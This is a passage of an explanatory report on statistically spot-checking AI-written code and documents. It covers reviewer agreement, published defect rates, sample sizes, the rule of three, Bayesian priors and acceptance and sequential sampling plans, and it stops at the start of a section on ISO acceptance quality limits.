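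Writing the grades down in advance helps only if reviewers apply them. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025) tested an AI tool that drafts summaries of laboratory and animal studies for drug companies seeking to start human trials. Beforehand, they defined a critical error as a misstatement or omission likely to change how a regulator reads the drug's safety, efficacy or compliance. Their two examples were a wrongly attributed "no observed adverse effect level", the highest dose at which a study saw no harm, and a missing analysis of the dose formulation, which is mandatory. They report that the drafts omitted that analysis every time and inappropriately assigned such levels to test-tube studies, yet they also report no critical errors. Perhaps the assessor was lenient because these were first drafts, but the definition makes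 no exception for drafts. Eser, Gozin and colleagues work for the tool's vendor and for the drug company whose old applications they used.

An item with three defects is still one defective item, so confusing the number of defects with the number of defective items can reverse a comparison. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, ran automated checkers on 285,249 Python functions written by human programmers and the same number written by each of three AI models. The checkers found more defects in the human code (429,247) than in the code from one of the models, DeepSeek-Coder (319,643). But a smaller share of the human functions had at least one defect, about 55% compared with 61% of DeepSeek-Coder's.

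### When reviewers disagree

Two careful people with the same written definition will still disagree about some items. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) had two annotators look at 50 pairs of code changes and decide whether the later change repaired a fault in the earlier one. They agreed on 45 pairs, or 90%. Chance alone would have produced agreement on a little over half the pairs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. Finer distinctions seem to be harder. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), the researchers agreed on only 64.1% of 844 labels when they sorted revisions of AI-written pull requests by type.

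When defects are rare, simple percent agreement overstates how consistently reviewers identify them. If two reviewers each flag a different item out of the same 100, they agree on 98% of the items even though they flagged none of the same defects.

The reviewers should each record a verdict before they talk to each other, so that the more senior one doesn't decide for both. A third person then settles any disagreements. In the study of consultation notes by Asgari and colleagues, this was a clinician with over 20 years' experience. If the third person can't decide, the cautious rule is to count the item as defective. If a dispute exposes a gap in the written requirement, the organisation should correct the requirement and apply the new wording to every item in the sample, including those on which both reviewers agreed.

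If the reviewers disagree on 10% of 60 items, the third person decides six verdicts, and a single defect means the sample is no longer clean. The third person therefore shouldn't be the manager who needs the batch to pass.

### Measured defect rates in AI-written code

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed 4,505 merged pull requests by five AI coding agents in popular open-source projects, mostly from the first half of 2025. For 22.9% of them, a later pull request labeled as a fix edited at least one of the same files within 30 days. Human annotators and an AI judge then checked whether the later change repaired something the earlier one had introduced. Counting only those cases lowered the rate to 4.5%, so the stricter definition alone cut the rate by four-fifths for the same pull requests.

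Even the 4.5% figure covers only repairs, so it omits defects that nobody noticed within a month or that someone fixed in a different file. The comparison with humans is more reliable because both groups worked in the same projects over the same period. In that comparison, 3.7% of the agents' pull requests and 2.3% of the humans' needed a verified fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for the agents' pull requests (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

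*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found the opposite, that agents introduce bugs about as often as humans or less often. It identified bug fixes by words such as "fix", "crash" or "fail" in the description of a later change. This loose keyword filter can't fully explain the different result, because Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found agents worse on their loose count as well.

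METR used a stricter test, in which maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches. Its main result covers only the patches that had passed an automated test suite. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of these, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected good human work. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model dated from late 2025.

Cotroneo and colleagues counted any violation of their checkers' rules, apart from rules on style and documentation. Between 27% and 70% of the AI-written functions had one, depending on the model and the programming language. Many of the violations were harmless, such as an input that the function never uses. They counted security weaknesses separately. ChatGPT's Python functions were less likely than the human-written ones to break a general rule (39% against 55%) but more likely to contain a security weakness (8.0%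 against 5.6%). The ChatGPT model was from April 2023, so the percentages themselves are of little use for a current tool.

### Measured defect rates in AI-written documents

Asgari and colleagues had 50 doctors check 450 AI-written consultation notes. Of the notes' 12,999 sentences, 1.47% contained something that the transcript didn't support, and 44% of those errors were major. The doctors also marked 3.45% of the transcript's sentences as wrongly omitted from the notes, and about one in six of those omissions was major. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, from a Japanese hospital, used the same two grades, major and minor, and rated 10 of 19 hallucinations as major.

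The ambient-listening study counted each whole note as one item and found invented content in 11.5% of notes and omissions in 18%. The 1.47% invention rate from Asgari and colleagues is per sentence, and their notes had about 29 sentences each. If errors were independent, about 35% of their notes would contain an invention, compared with 11.5% in the ambient-listening study.

The 1.47% also combines results from 18 configurations of software that Asgari and colleagues were developing, so it doesn't describe any single tool. One configuration, which extracted facts from the transcript before writing the note, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations, and they dropped it.

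Eser and colleagues report that all of the summaries omitted the dose-formulation analysis and 35% lacked essential elements of the study design. They also say that 10% to 25% of the generated content needed revision, but they present this range as a restatement of the overall quality scores, 70% and 78%, that their assessor gave the drafts for two drug applications. Those scores also reflect qualities such as length and emphasis, so the range does not measure the share of false statements.

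| Study | Item | What counted as a defect | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Merged pull request | Someone repaired it within 30 days | 4.5% |
| METR | Patch that passed automated tests | A maintainer would not merge it | About half, after adjustment |
| Cotroneo and colleagues | Function | It broke a checker's rule | 27% to 70% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentence in a consultation note | The transcript did not support it | 1.47% |
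| *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* | Draft consultation note | It contained invented content | 11.5% |

The rows differ in the item, the definition of a defect, the way of finding defects and the age of the models, so the last column doesn't show that AI writes better medical notes than code. A bank also can't use any of these rates for its own tool.

A bank that wants to know whether its AI tool does worse than its staff should sample human-written changes from the same systems and the same month as the AI-generated ones, and apply the same definition of a defect to both. It should also hide each change's origin from the reviewers, as METR did.

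### Listing the AI-written items

A random draw needs a complete list of the batch, and an organisation may not have one for its AI-written work. Researchers face the same problem and rely on traces left by the tools or their users. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) used the records that the version-control system Git keeps of each change, which show some AI authors but miss part of the AI-assisted work. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched public code for comments such as "by ChatGPT", but acknowledge that many developers never leave one, particularly in commercial work.

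An item without a label can't be selected, so the conclusion can't cover it. This matters more when labels don't go missing at random. For example, a developer who pastes in code from a chatbot the company has banned is unlikely to label it, and that may be the code that most needs review. Labels that the tool applies automatically are safer than labels that depend on someone's memory or honesty.

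Changes written partly by AI need their own counting rule. An engineer may rewrite half of an AI-written function, or accept one suggested line in a 200-line change. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect companies to need systems that track which portions AI wrote, and cite a labelling standard proposed by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. For a spot-check, a cruder rule is often enough, such as counting a change as AI-written if an AI tool produced any of its code. If nearly every change then qualifies, the bank may as well list them all and record the origin of each as well as it can. Sampling from the full list makes the estimate for AI-written changes less precise. If 1,000 of 1,500 changes are AI-written, a sample of 60 will include only about 40 of them. If those 40 are clean, the upper bound on the defect rate for AI-written changes is about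 7%, compared with 5% if all 60 were AI-written and clean.

Chan and colleagues need these labels for a measurement they propose to companies that use AI to develop AI. For random subsets of AI-generated outputs, such as pull requests and data analyses, a company would record what kind of human review each one had, how much AI helped with that review, and which defects were found, when, and how serious they were. It would report the share of defective outputs and the time to discovery for each severity grade. The time to discovery is useful to a bank too, because a defect found in June in a change that passed March's spot-check is evidence about March's reviewers. The proposal also breaks the defect share down by level of review. This comparison could mislead, since an organisation that reviews its riskiest outputs most closely may find the most defects in them. Chan and colleagues rate the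 measurement's feasibility as low to moderate.

The list also needs duplicates removed, because an item that appears twice has twice the chance of selection. More than a quarter of the 82,413 files that Schreiber and Tippe first collected were duplicates. It also helps to compare the number of items on the list with an independent count, such as the repository's total of merged changes for the month.

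### Drawing the sample

The sample should be drawn after the outputs are final. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* found that 214 of 475 merged AI-written pull requests (45%) had changed between submission and merging, and that nearly half of the revisions fixed bugs. A sample of first submissions would therefore measure the tool's drafts, which is useful to know but isn't what customers receive. Drawing early also lets people find out which items reviewers will read, and they may take more care with those. If the review must happen before release, "final" means approved and ready to go live, with no further edits.

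The organisation then freezes the list, records a version identifier for each item so that later edits are visible, and numbers the rows. A computer picks 60 different numbers between 1 and 1,000. If a risk class is to have its own sample, it gets a separate list and draw.

Random number software starts from a "seed". The same software, seed and list always give the same sample, so a supervisor can repeat the draw. But someone who can choose the seed can try twenty and keep the sample that looks easiest. To prevent this, the organisation can commit beforehand to using a seed that nobody there controls, such as the winning numbers of a public lottery held after the list is frozen.

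Some sampled items will be hard to judge because the source document is missing or the only person who understands the payment system is on leave. Swapping them for easier items removes the kind of work where defects may be most common. The organisation should either find someone who can judge the item or count it as defective.

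## How many items must be checked to catch a rare defect?

Once the organisation has frozen the list, someone must decide how many items the computer should pick. For a 95% chance of catching at least one defective item, the earlier rule of thumb (three divided by the defect rate) gives 60 items if one in 20 is defective and 3,000 if one in 1,000 is.

These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every defective item they read and that defects occur independently, so one defective item doesn't make others more likely. In practice, reviewers miss some defects and defects cluster, and both tend to increase the number of items that must be checked.

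### The detection formula

Call the defect rate p. A randomly chosen item is sound with probability 1 − p, two items are both sound with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n items are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The sample catches something unless all n items are sound, so:

detection power = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For 60 items at a 5% defect rate, this is 1 − 0.95^60, or 95.4%.

To choose a sample size, fix the power and solve for n. For 95% power, (1 − p)^n must be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

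n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

At a 5% defect rate this is −2.996 divided by −0.0513, or 58.4, which rounds up to 59 items. The last column of the table is based on a review time of ten minutes per item.

| Defect rate | Items for 90% power | Items for 95% power | Items for 99% power | Reading time at 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 | 10 hours |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 | 50 hours |
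| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 500 hours |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 5,000 hours |

Going from 95% to 99% power increases the work by about half, but each tenfold cut in the defect rate multiplies it by ten. One reviewer could check the 59 items in the first row in little more than a day, while the 29,956 in the last row would take about three years. At a defect rate of 0.1%, a sample of 59 items catches a defect less than 6% of the time.

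Medical researchers plan small trials in the same way. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, use the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that can permanently damage the hearing of up to 31% of patients. A researcher with a protective treatment wants to know how many patients must avoid hearing damage to rule out a rate of 31% at 90% confidence. The formula gives ln(0.10) / ln(0.69), or 6.2, so seven patients are enough. The result supports only a weak claim, because a rate of 28% would still be compatible with it.

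### The rule of three

After a clean sample, the same equation gives the upper bound. The question is now which defect rate would produce a clean sample of n items only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. The equation then becomes n × p ≈ 2.996, so the upper bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The numerator is 2.3 for 90% confidence and 4.6 for 99%.

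The rule overestimates slightly with 60 clean items, giving 5% instead of the exact 4.9%. With 20 it gives 15% instead of 13.9%, and with ten it gives 30% instead of 25.9%. The exact formula is better for samples this small.

The exact formula is easy to get wrong, though. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (Browne and Eddings, 2002) includes separate letters from each author to a statistics journal about clean samples. Browne's letter had 0.95 where the formula needs 0.05, which was corrected in the reply. For 60 clean items, that error would change the upper bound from 4.9% to 0.09%. Comparing the result with 3/n would catch it.

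### Small batches need fewer checks

The detection formula does not account for the advantage of never reading the same item twice, which is large only when the sample is a sizeable share of the batch. The hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, does account for it.

Suppose a batch of 500 documents contains five defective ones, a rate of 1%, and reviewers read 225. They miss all five only if all five are among the 275 unread documents. The first defective document is there with probability 275/500. If it is, the second takes one of the other 274 unread places out of 499, and so on:

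275/500 × 274/499 × 273/498 × 272/497 × 271/496 = 4.95%

So 95% power requires at least 225 checks, compared with 299 under the simpler formula. The table shows how the required number of checks grows with batch size when the defect rate stays at 1%.

| Batch | Defective items | Checks for 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 95 |
| 200 | 2 | 155 |
| 500 | 5 | 225 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 258 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 294 |
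| 100,000 | 1,000 | 298 |

In the top row, the chance of finding the single defective item equals the share of the batch that reviewers read. Sampling saves almost no reading in this case, so the team might as well read the remaining five documents.

Klie and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the simpler formula is acceptable when the sample is less than a tenth of the batch. They warn that above that, it often gives a larger sample than necessary. In the example of 500 documents, it would add 74 unnecessary readings.

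The right formula also depends on whether the claim is about the batch or the tool that wrote it. JMP's *Acceptance Single Sampling Plan* (2025), a help page for a statistics package, uses the hypergeometric calculation for a batch of fixed size and the simpler one for a continuing process. If reviewers read all 500 documents in a batch and find no defects, the batch has no defects, but the upper bound on the tool's long-run defect rate is still 0.6%, because 500 documents are only a sample of its output. A manager making a claim about the tool therefore can't use the smaller sample sizes that the hypergeometric calculation allows for small batches.

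### What a clean sample leaves open

A sample of 60 items will often contain no defects across a range of defect rates. This happens 94% of the time if the true rate is 0.1%, 55% of the time if it is 1%, and 30% of the time if it is 2%. A clean sample makes a 5% rate implausible but does little to distinguish between the lower rates.

The upper bound is therefore a poor estimate of the actual rate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, under regulatory guidance, drug companies should apply the rule of three when a side effect never appeared in the trials and doctors report it only after the drug is on sale. As a result, a company may have to list the side effect as more frequent than it really is.

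The upper bound is higher for any part of the sample than for the whole, as with the AI-written changes in a mixed list. If only 12 of the 60 clean changes are database scripts, the upper bound for those scripts is 22%.

The bound also does not limit the number of defective items in the next sample. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, point out that people have wrongly extended the rule to claim that three is a reasonable maximum for the number of events in a later sample. If the true rate were 5%, the next sample of 60 would contain more than three defective items about 35% of the time.

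*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends that when a trial reports no harm, readers ask how thoroughly the trial's researchers looked for it, and how many patients they followed and for how long. The formulas account only for the number checked and assume the search was thorough.

The upper bound, which people often use to be on the safe side, can make a danger look smaller. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) describe an experimental screening programme in which Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the rare disorder depended on how often the test gave false alarms. It was less than 2% if they used the rule-of-three bound of 3 in 13,000 as the false-alarm rate, but 5.3% if they used their best estimate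 of 1 in 14,000.

A bank would make the same mistake if it used the upper bound on its own engineers' defect rate as the standard for an AI tool. Checking ten human-written changes and finding no defects gives an upper bound of 26%. Checking fewer would give a higher bound, which would be easier for the tool to meet.

### When the sample contains a defect

If the reviewers find one defective item among the 60, the observed rate is 1.7%, but the true rate could easily be higher. The exact upper bound on the true rate, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, is the defect rate at which a sample of 60 would contain one defective item or none only 5% of the time.

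The chance of no defective items is (1 − p)^60. The chance of exactly one is 60 × p × (1 − p)^59, since any of the 60 could be the defective one. These two chances add up to 0.05 when p is 7.7%. The Excel formula for this p is BETA.INV(0.95, 2, 59), where 2 is the number of defective items plus one and 59 is the number of sound items.

| Defective items in 60 | Observed rate | Upper bound (95%) |
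|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 12.4% |

Finding one defective item raises the bound by more than half. For larger samples, the numerator of the rule of three rises from 3 to about 4.7 after one defective item and to about 6.3 after two. Cook's *First time seeing a rare event* uses a Bayesian method and also gets 4.7/n for the top of the interval after one event. Whether a batch with one defective item should still pass is a separate decision, which the organisation should make before drawing the sample.

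Two people can apply the exact method to the same sample and report different answers. The table uses a one-sided bound, which assigns the whole 5% risk of error to the possibility that matters here, that the true defect rate is higher than stated. Klie and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which also gives a lower limit and splits the 5% between the two limits. For 60 items with no defects, the upper limit is 4.9% with the one-sided bound and 6.0% with the two-sided interval. Both methods are legitimate, but a bank that switches between them from month to month will seem to improve or deteriorate even if its defect rate hasn't changed.

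The exact method is slightly conservative. Defect counts are whole numbers, so the method can't hit 95% exactly at every true rate, and it is designed never to fall below 95%. Klie and colleagues accept this because the familiar textbook method, which takes the observed rate plus or minus a margin based on the bell curve, works badly near zero. After a clean sample, its margin is zero, which would imply that the batch is perfect. After one defective item in 60, its one-sided upper bound is 4.4%, which is lower than the exact bound for finding none in 60.

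### Using the results of earlier batches

The calculations so far do not use anything the bank knew before it drew the sample. If reviewers also checked 60 random changes in each of the previous three months and found no defects, it seems wasteful to discard those results. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible defect rates before the new sample, and updates it with the new results to produce the posterior.

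The usual prior for a defect rate is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. Using the prior Beta(a, b) is roughly equivalent to having already checked a + b items and found a of them defective. If reviewers then find r defective items in a sample of n, they add r to a and n − r to b, which gives the posterior Beta(a + r, b + n − r).

Beta(1, 1) treats every defect rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After 60 clean items it becomes Beta(1, 61), which gives a 95% probability that the defect rate is below 4.8%, almost the same limit as the rule of three gives. If the bank adds the 180 earlier clean items at full weight, the posterior is Beta(1, 241) and the 4.8% limit falls to 1.2%.

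Full weight is justified only if the earlier batches came from essentially the same process. A bank that is less sure can count each earlier item as a fraction of a new one:

| Weight of the 180 earlier clean items | 95% upper figure after 60 new clean items |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| One quarter | 2.8% |
| One half | 2.0% |
| Full | 1.2% |

Unlike a confidence level, a Bayesian probability applies directly to the defect rate, given the prior. It can also temper excessive optimism about a clean sample. With a Beta(1, 1) prior and 60 clean items, the probability that the next 60 will all be clean is only about 50%.

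### Does the prior carry the conclusion?

A supervisor could reasonably object that the bank got its better figure by assuming it. An example from Winkler and colleagues shows how much such an assumption can lower the figure. A dye that radiologists inject before a scan is known to cause a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. A new dye has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new dye. Winkler and colleagues instead start from a prior centred on the old dye's 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the new dye's rate is below 0.75%. Their upper figure after the 167 patients is 0.11%.

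Their prior has the weight of only 28 patients, but it is the main reason the upper figure is as low as 0.11%. To reach 0.11% by the rule of three, a hospital would need about 2,700 patients without a reaction. The prior has this effect because the distribution they fitted to those two judgements puts most of its probability extremely close to zero. When they varied the prior's weight but kept the same average, the upper figure rose as high as 0.4%.

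Winkler and colleagues reply that avoiding an informative prior doesn't make the analysis objective. Several standard priors supposedly express no opinion, yet after ten clean items the upper limit on the rate ranges from nearly zero to 23.8%, depending on which one the analyst picks. All of them also put half their probability on rates above 50%, which nobody would believe about a medical dye or a working code tool. In their answer to the letters, they recommend that analysts commit to a prior, report the posterior, and show how the result changes under other reasonable priors.

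Eddings would rather report the likelihood, which is how probable the observed sample is at each possible defect rate. A sample of 60 items with no defects is one-twentieth as probable at a defect rate of 4.9% as at a rate of zero, and calculating this requires no prior. But he agrees that people who have to make a decision need a realistic prior.

In a spot-check, the source of the prior matters because a supervisor can inspect the records of three earlier random samples and dispute the weight the bank gave them, but can do little to check an engineer's confidence in the tool. The bank can also report the bound from the new sample alone next to the Bayesian figure, so that the supervisor can see whether the bank needs the prior to get below its tolerable rate.

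### Defects per item and failures per hour

A defect rate measures the share of items that are faulty, but the users of a running system care about how often it fails. Suppose one code change contains a fault that affects one payment in a million. A spot-check would count the change as one defective item in any system, but the fault would cause a failure about every 28 hours in a system that handles ten payments a second and about every 83 years in one that handles 1,000 payments a month.

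Converting between the chance of failure per input and the chance of failure per flight requires knowing how often the system runs the code. Butler and Finelli (1993) make this conversion for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They start with the detection formula, using n for the number of inputs the program receives and p for its chance of failing on each one. An aircraft system might have to keep its chance of failure below one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. At ten inputs a second, the program receives 360,000 inputs during the flight, so the permitted chance of failure per input is about 2.8 in a million billion.

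So a bank can't base a promise about outages only on a finding that fewer than 1% of changes are defective. It would also need to know which defects cause failures and how often customers trigger them. Tests on realistic traffic and records from live operation are better evidence about outages.

### Why sampling can't establish extremely low rates

Under the rule of three, reviewers would have to check three billion items and find no defects to rule out a defect rate of one in a billion with 95% confidence. At ten minutes per item, this would take 500 million hours.

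Butler and Finelli of NASA found that automated testing could not reach such rates either. A system that meets the aircraft requirement fails on average once in ten billion hours, so one test machine would need more than a million years to produce a failure, and 10,000 machines would need 114 years. The exception is software that receives inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait is 16 days. Butler and Finelli doubt that many critical systems are like this, and someone still has to decide whether each answer is correct.

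They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to track how a program's failure rate falls as engineers remove bugs, and project the trend. In one experiment, the failure rate dropped from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

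Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version failed independently on one input in a million, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Showing that such joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that a single program fails rarely enough.

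A Bayesian prior doesn't justify the claim either. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examine what an observer must already believe to conclude, after a system runs for 1,000 hours without failure, that it has an even chance of running for a million hours. In one example, the observer puts that chance at 46% before the test and 50% after it. The objection about priors holds in this example because the observer had nearly all of that confidence before the test.

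Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject the use of these results to defend certifying software by how carefully its developers worked. Some engineers had drawn that conclusion because nobody can measure the failure rate. But good practice doesn't guarantee an extremely low failure rate, and Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence of how much it helps. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit for every system. Cheaper computers have made far longer tests possible since 1993, although doubts about whether the test correctly separates right answers from wrong ones then start to matter more than the number of tests.

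When a requirement is stricter than the evidence can support, their 1993 paper gives three options. The organisation can use the system with limited confidence that it is safe enough, decide not to use it, or set a less demanding requirement and openly defend it as a judgement about acceptable risk.

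## When should a batch be accepted, rejected or checked in full?

In acceptance sampling, the organisation decides whether to release a batch by following a rule it wrote down before anyone read an item. Reviewers read a set number of items, and the batch passes if no more than a certain number of them, called the acceptance number, are defective. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?* from NIST, the US government's measurement institute, the main purpose is to decide about a batch, not to estimate its quality.

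The rule can produce two kinds of error. A bad batch passes if too few of its defects land in the sample, and engineers call the chance of this the consumer's risk. A good batch fails if its few defects happen to land in the sample, and the chance of this is the producer's risk. At a bank, the first error harms customers, while the second makes the bank's reviewers spend time on a batch that was fine.

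### Three plans that rule out a 5% defect rate

The detection formula gave a sample of 59 items if no defective items are allowed. The bank needs 93 items to allow one defective item and 124 to allow two. Under each plan, a batch with a 5% defect rate passes at most 5% of the time, so a pass supports the same claim in all three cases.

The plans differ in what they do to better batches. The operating characteristic curve shows this by plotting the chance that a batch passes against its true defect rate. Here are some points on the three curves:

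| True defect rate | 59 items, none defective allowed | 93 items, one allowed | 124 items, two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 74% | 92% | 98% |
| 1% | 55% | 76% | 87% |
| 2% | 30% | 44% | 55% |
| 3% | 17% | 23% | 28% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

With the 59-item plan, a tool with a 1% defect rate fails almost every other month, although the tolerable rate is 5%. The larger samples make these mistaken rejections rarer, but they also let through more batches with defect rates of 2% and 3%. This is a drawback only if the bank considers such batches unacceptable.

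The smallest sample can also lead to the most reading. If reviewers check every rejected batch of 1,000 in full, the average number of items they read is the sample size plus the chance of rejection times the number of items left. For a tool with a 1% defect rate, the average is about 480 items a month under the 59-item plan, 309 under the 93-item plan and 237 under the 124-item plan. Even at a 0.1% defect rate, the 93-item plan requires slightly less reading than the 59-item plan, at about 97 items a month against 113.

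A bank can also set limits on the risks of rejecting a good batch and accepting a bad one, then work out the plan from them. Grubbs (1949), in *On Designing Single Sampling Inspection Plans*, looked for the smallest sample that accepts, say, 95% of good batches and rejects 90% of bad ones. Klie and colleagues describe a simple search for such plans. It starts with an acceptance number of zero and finds the smallest sample that rejects bad batches often enough. If that sample also accepts good batches often enough, the search stops. Otherwise, the acceptance number goes up by one and the search repeats. If a 1% defect rate counts as good, a 5% rate counts as bad and each risk is capped at 5%, the search ends at 181 items with up to four defective ones allowed. Reviewers read about three times as many items as under the 59-item plan, but a batch with a 1% defect rate now passes 96% of the time.

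Reviewers can use one sample to test for several grades of defect. They might read 124 items and accept the batch if at most two have a minor defect and none has a serious one. A pass would rule out a rate of 5% or more for minor defects and about 2.4% or more for serious ones.

### Why reviewers can't stop when the sample looks good

The error rates of a fixed-size plan hold only if reviewers follow it to the end. Suppose they plan to read 59 items but accept the batch after finding the first 20 clean. If the batch has a 5% defect rate, the first 20 items they read will all be clean 36% of the time, so their risk of accepting it is 36% instead of 5%.

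Adding items after a bad result is a subtler version of the same mistake. Reviewers might find one defective item among the 59, then read 34 more because a 93-item plan allows one defective. If they find a second, they continue to 124 items, where two are allowed. Each of the three plans is sound by itself, but a bank that moves to the next plan whenever a sample fails will pass a batch with 5% defective items about 9% of the time.

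The ISO standard *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (2017) requires the inspector to choose the type of plan before inspection starts and forbids changing it during inspection.

Reviewers can safely stop checking a sample once the remaining items can't change the verdict. Under the 59-item plan, the batch fails as soon as one defective item appears. Reviewers may still want to finish the sample to learn more about how bad the batch is and what kinds of defects it contains.

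### Double sampling

Some plans let reviewers stop early and account for this in their error rates. In double sampling, reviewers read a first sample and take a second only if the first result is unclear. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a chapter on quality-control software, gives an example for a batch of 1,000. The reviewers read 88 items. They accept the batch if at most one is defective and reject it if four or more are. If two or three are defective, they read another 88 and accept the batch if the two samples contain no more than four defective items in total.

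A batch with a 1% defect rate passes this double-sampling plan 98% of the time, and one with a 5% rate passes about 8% of the time. A single-sample plan that performs about as well needs 134 items and allows up to three defective ones. With the double plan, reviewers read about 106 items on average when the defect rate is 1%, though occasionally they have to read all 176.

### Wald's sequential test

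In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald extended this idea to a test that can stop after any item. It compares how well two defect rates explain the results so far. If the good rate is 1% and the bad rate is 5%, a defective item is five times as likely at the bad rate, so each one multiplies the odds in favour of the bad rate by 5. A sound item is slightly less likely at the bad rate, so each one multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96.

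The odds start at 1. If each error may happen 5% of the time, the reviewers reject the batch when the odds reach 19 (0.95 divided by 0.05) and accept it when they fall to 1/19. In practice, nobody has to calculate odds during the review, since the limits translate into counts:

| Defective items so far | Accept once this many items have been read | Reject if the latest defect came by this item |
|---|---|---|
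| 0 | 72 | – |
| 1 | 112 | – |
| 2 | 152 | 8th |
| 3 | 192 | 48th |
| 4 | 232 | 88th |

Each defective item adds 40 items to the number a reviewer must read before accepting the batch. For a tool with a 1% defect rate, the reviewer reads about 110 items on average, compared with 181 under the fixed-size plan with the same two risks. Schenkelberg, writing for reliability engineers, uses the same two defect rates but accepts a 10% chance of failing a good batch and a 20% chance of passing a bad one. His test accepts a batch after 37 clean items, which shows that a sequential test may be short because it tolerates more error.

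Sequential sampling saves the most when a batch is clearly good or clearly bad. For very good batches, ISO puts the maximum saving at 85% of the fixed sample size, compared with 37% for double sampling. If the true rate lies between the two limits, reviewers can need to check many items before the count supports a decision. ISO's plans therefore set a maximum sample size in advance and account for it when calculating the error rates.

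Sequential testing also makes review hard to schedule, because nobody knows beforehand whether a batch will take 72 items or 200. Having several people review at once can also bias the test if results are counted in the order reviewers finish, because the easy items come first and may have the fewest errors. Results should be counted in the order of the random draw.

### Evidence from data annotation

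Klie and colleagues tested how much reading these plans save when the items are labels that people attach to text for training AI models. They compared acceptance sampling with estimating the error rate, in which checkers read enough items to state the rate within a chosen margin. For batches of 1,000, they calculated the average sample size under two sets of requirements. Under the strict set, acceptance sampling had to accept 99% of batches with 1% errors and reject 90% of batches with 3% errors, and estimates had to be within one percentage point. The relaxed set replaced those error rates with 2% and 5% and allowed more room for error.

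The best method was sequential sampling with a maximum size. It needed up to 50% fewer items than estimating the rate.

They then drew 1,000 simulated samples from each of two real datasets whose errors other researchers had already counted. In a set of news sentences, 6.4% contained an error, far above either limit. Under the strict requirements, the sequential plan needed about 92 sentences on average to reach a verdict, which was nearly always to reject. A fixed-size plan needed 585, and estimating the error rate needed at least 803. In a set of film reviews, 2.0% had the wrong label, which is between the strict limits. The sequential plan needed about 462 reviews, and the verdicts were split.

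Most of the saving came from stopping early. Under the relaxed requirements, the fixed-size plan needed 305 film reviews, more than the 260 needed to estimate the rate. Estimating the rate also gives the organisation a number to compare from month to month, while a sequential plan that stops after 92 items gives only a rough estimate.

This evidence comes from data annotation, and nobody tried the plans in a live annotation project. A reviewer can judge a label on a sentence in seconds, but may need ten minutes or more for a code change. A bank would therefore save more time on each item it doesn't have to read, but would also find it harder to keep reviewers waiting for the next draw.

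### What an acceptance quality limit promises

Many organisations take their sampling plans from published tables instead of calculating them. The best known tables are in ISO 2859-1 and its American counterpart, ANSI/ASQ Z1.4. The current edition of ISO 2859-1, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), covers records and administrative procedures as well as manufactured goods, so an organisation could apply it to AI-written documents.

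The user looks up a plan by batch size and acceptance quality limit (AQL), which older texts call the acceptable quality level. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999), the previous edition, defines the AQL as the worst tolerable process average over a continuing series of batches. An AQL of 1.5% therefore doesn't guarantee that a batch that passes has at most 1.5% defective items, although people often read it that way. The tables are designed to accept the great majority of batches at the AQL, which protects the producer. They don't directly limit the chance that a much worse batch passes.

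*Attribute Sampling Plans* lists the ISO plans for batches of 1,201 to 3,200 items and an AQL of 1.5%. The last three columns below follow from the sample sizes and acceptance numbers:

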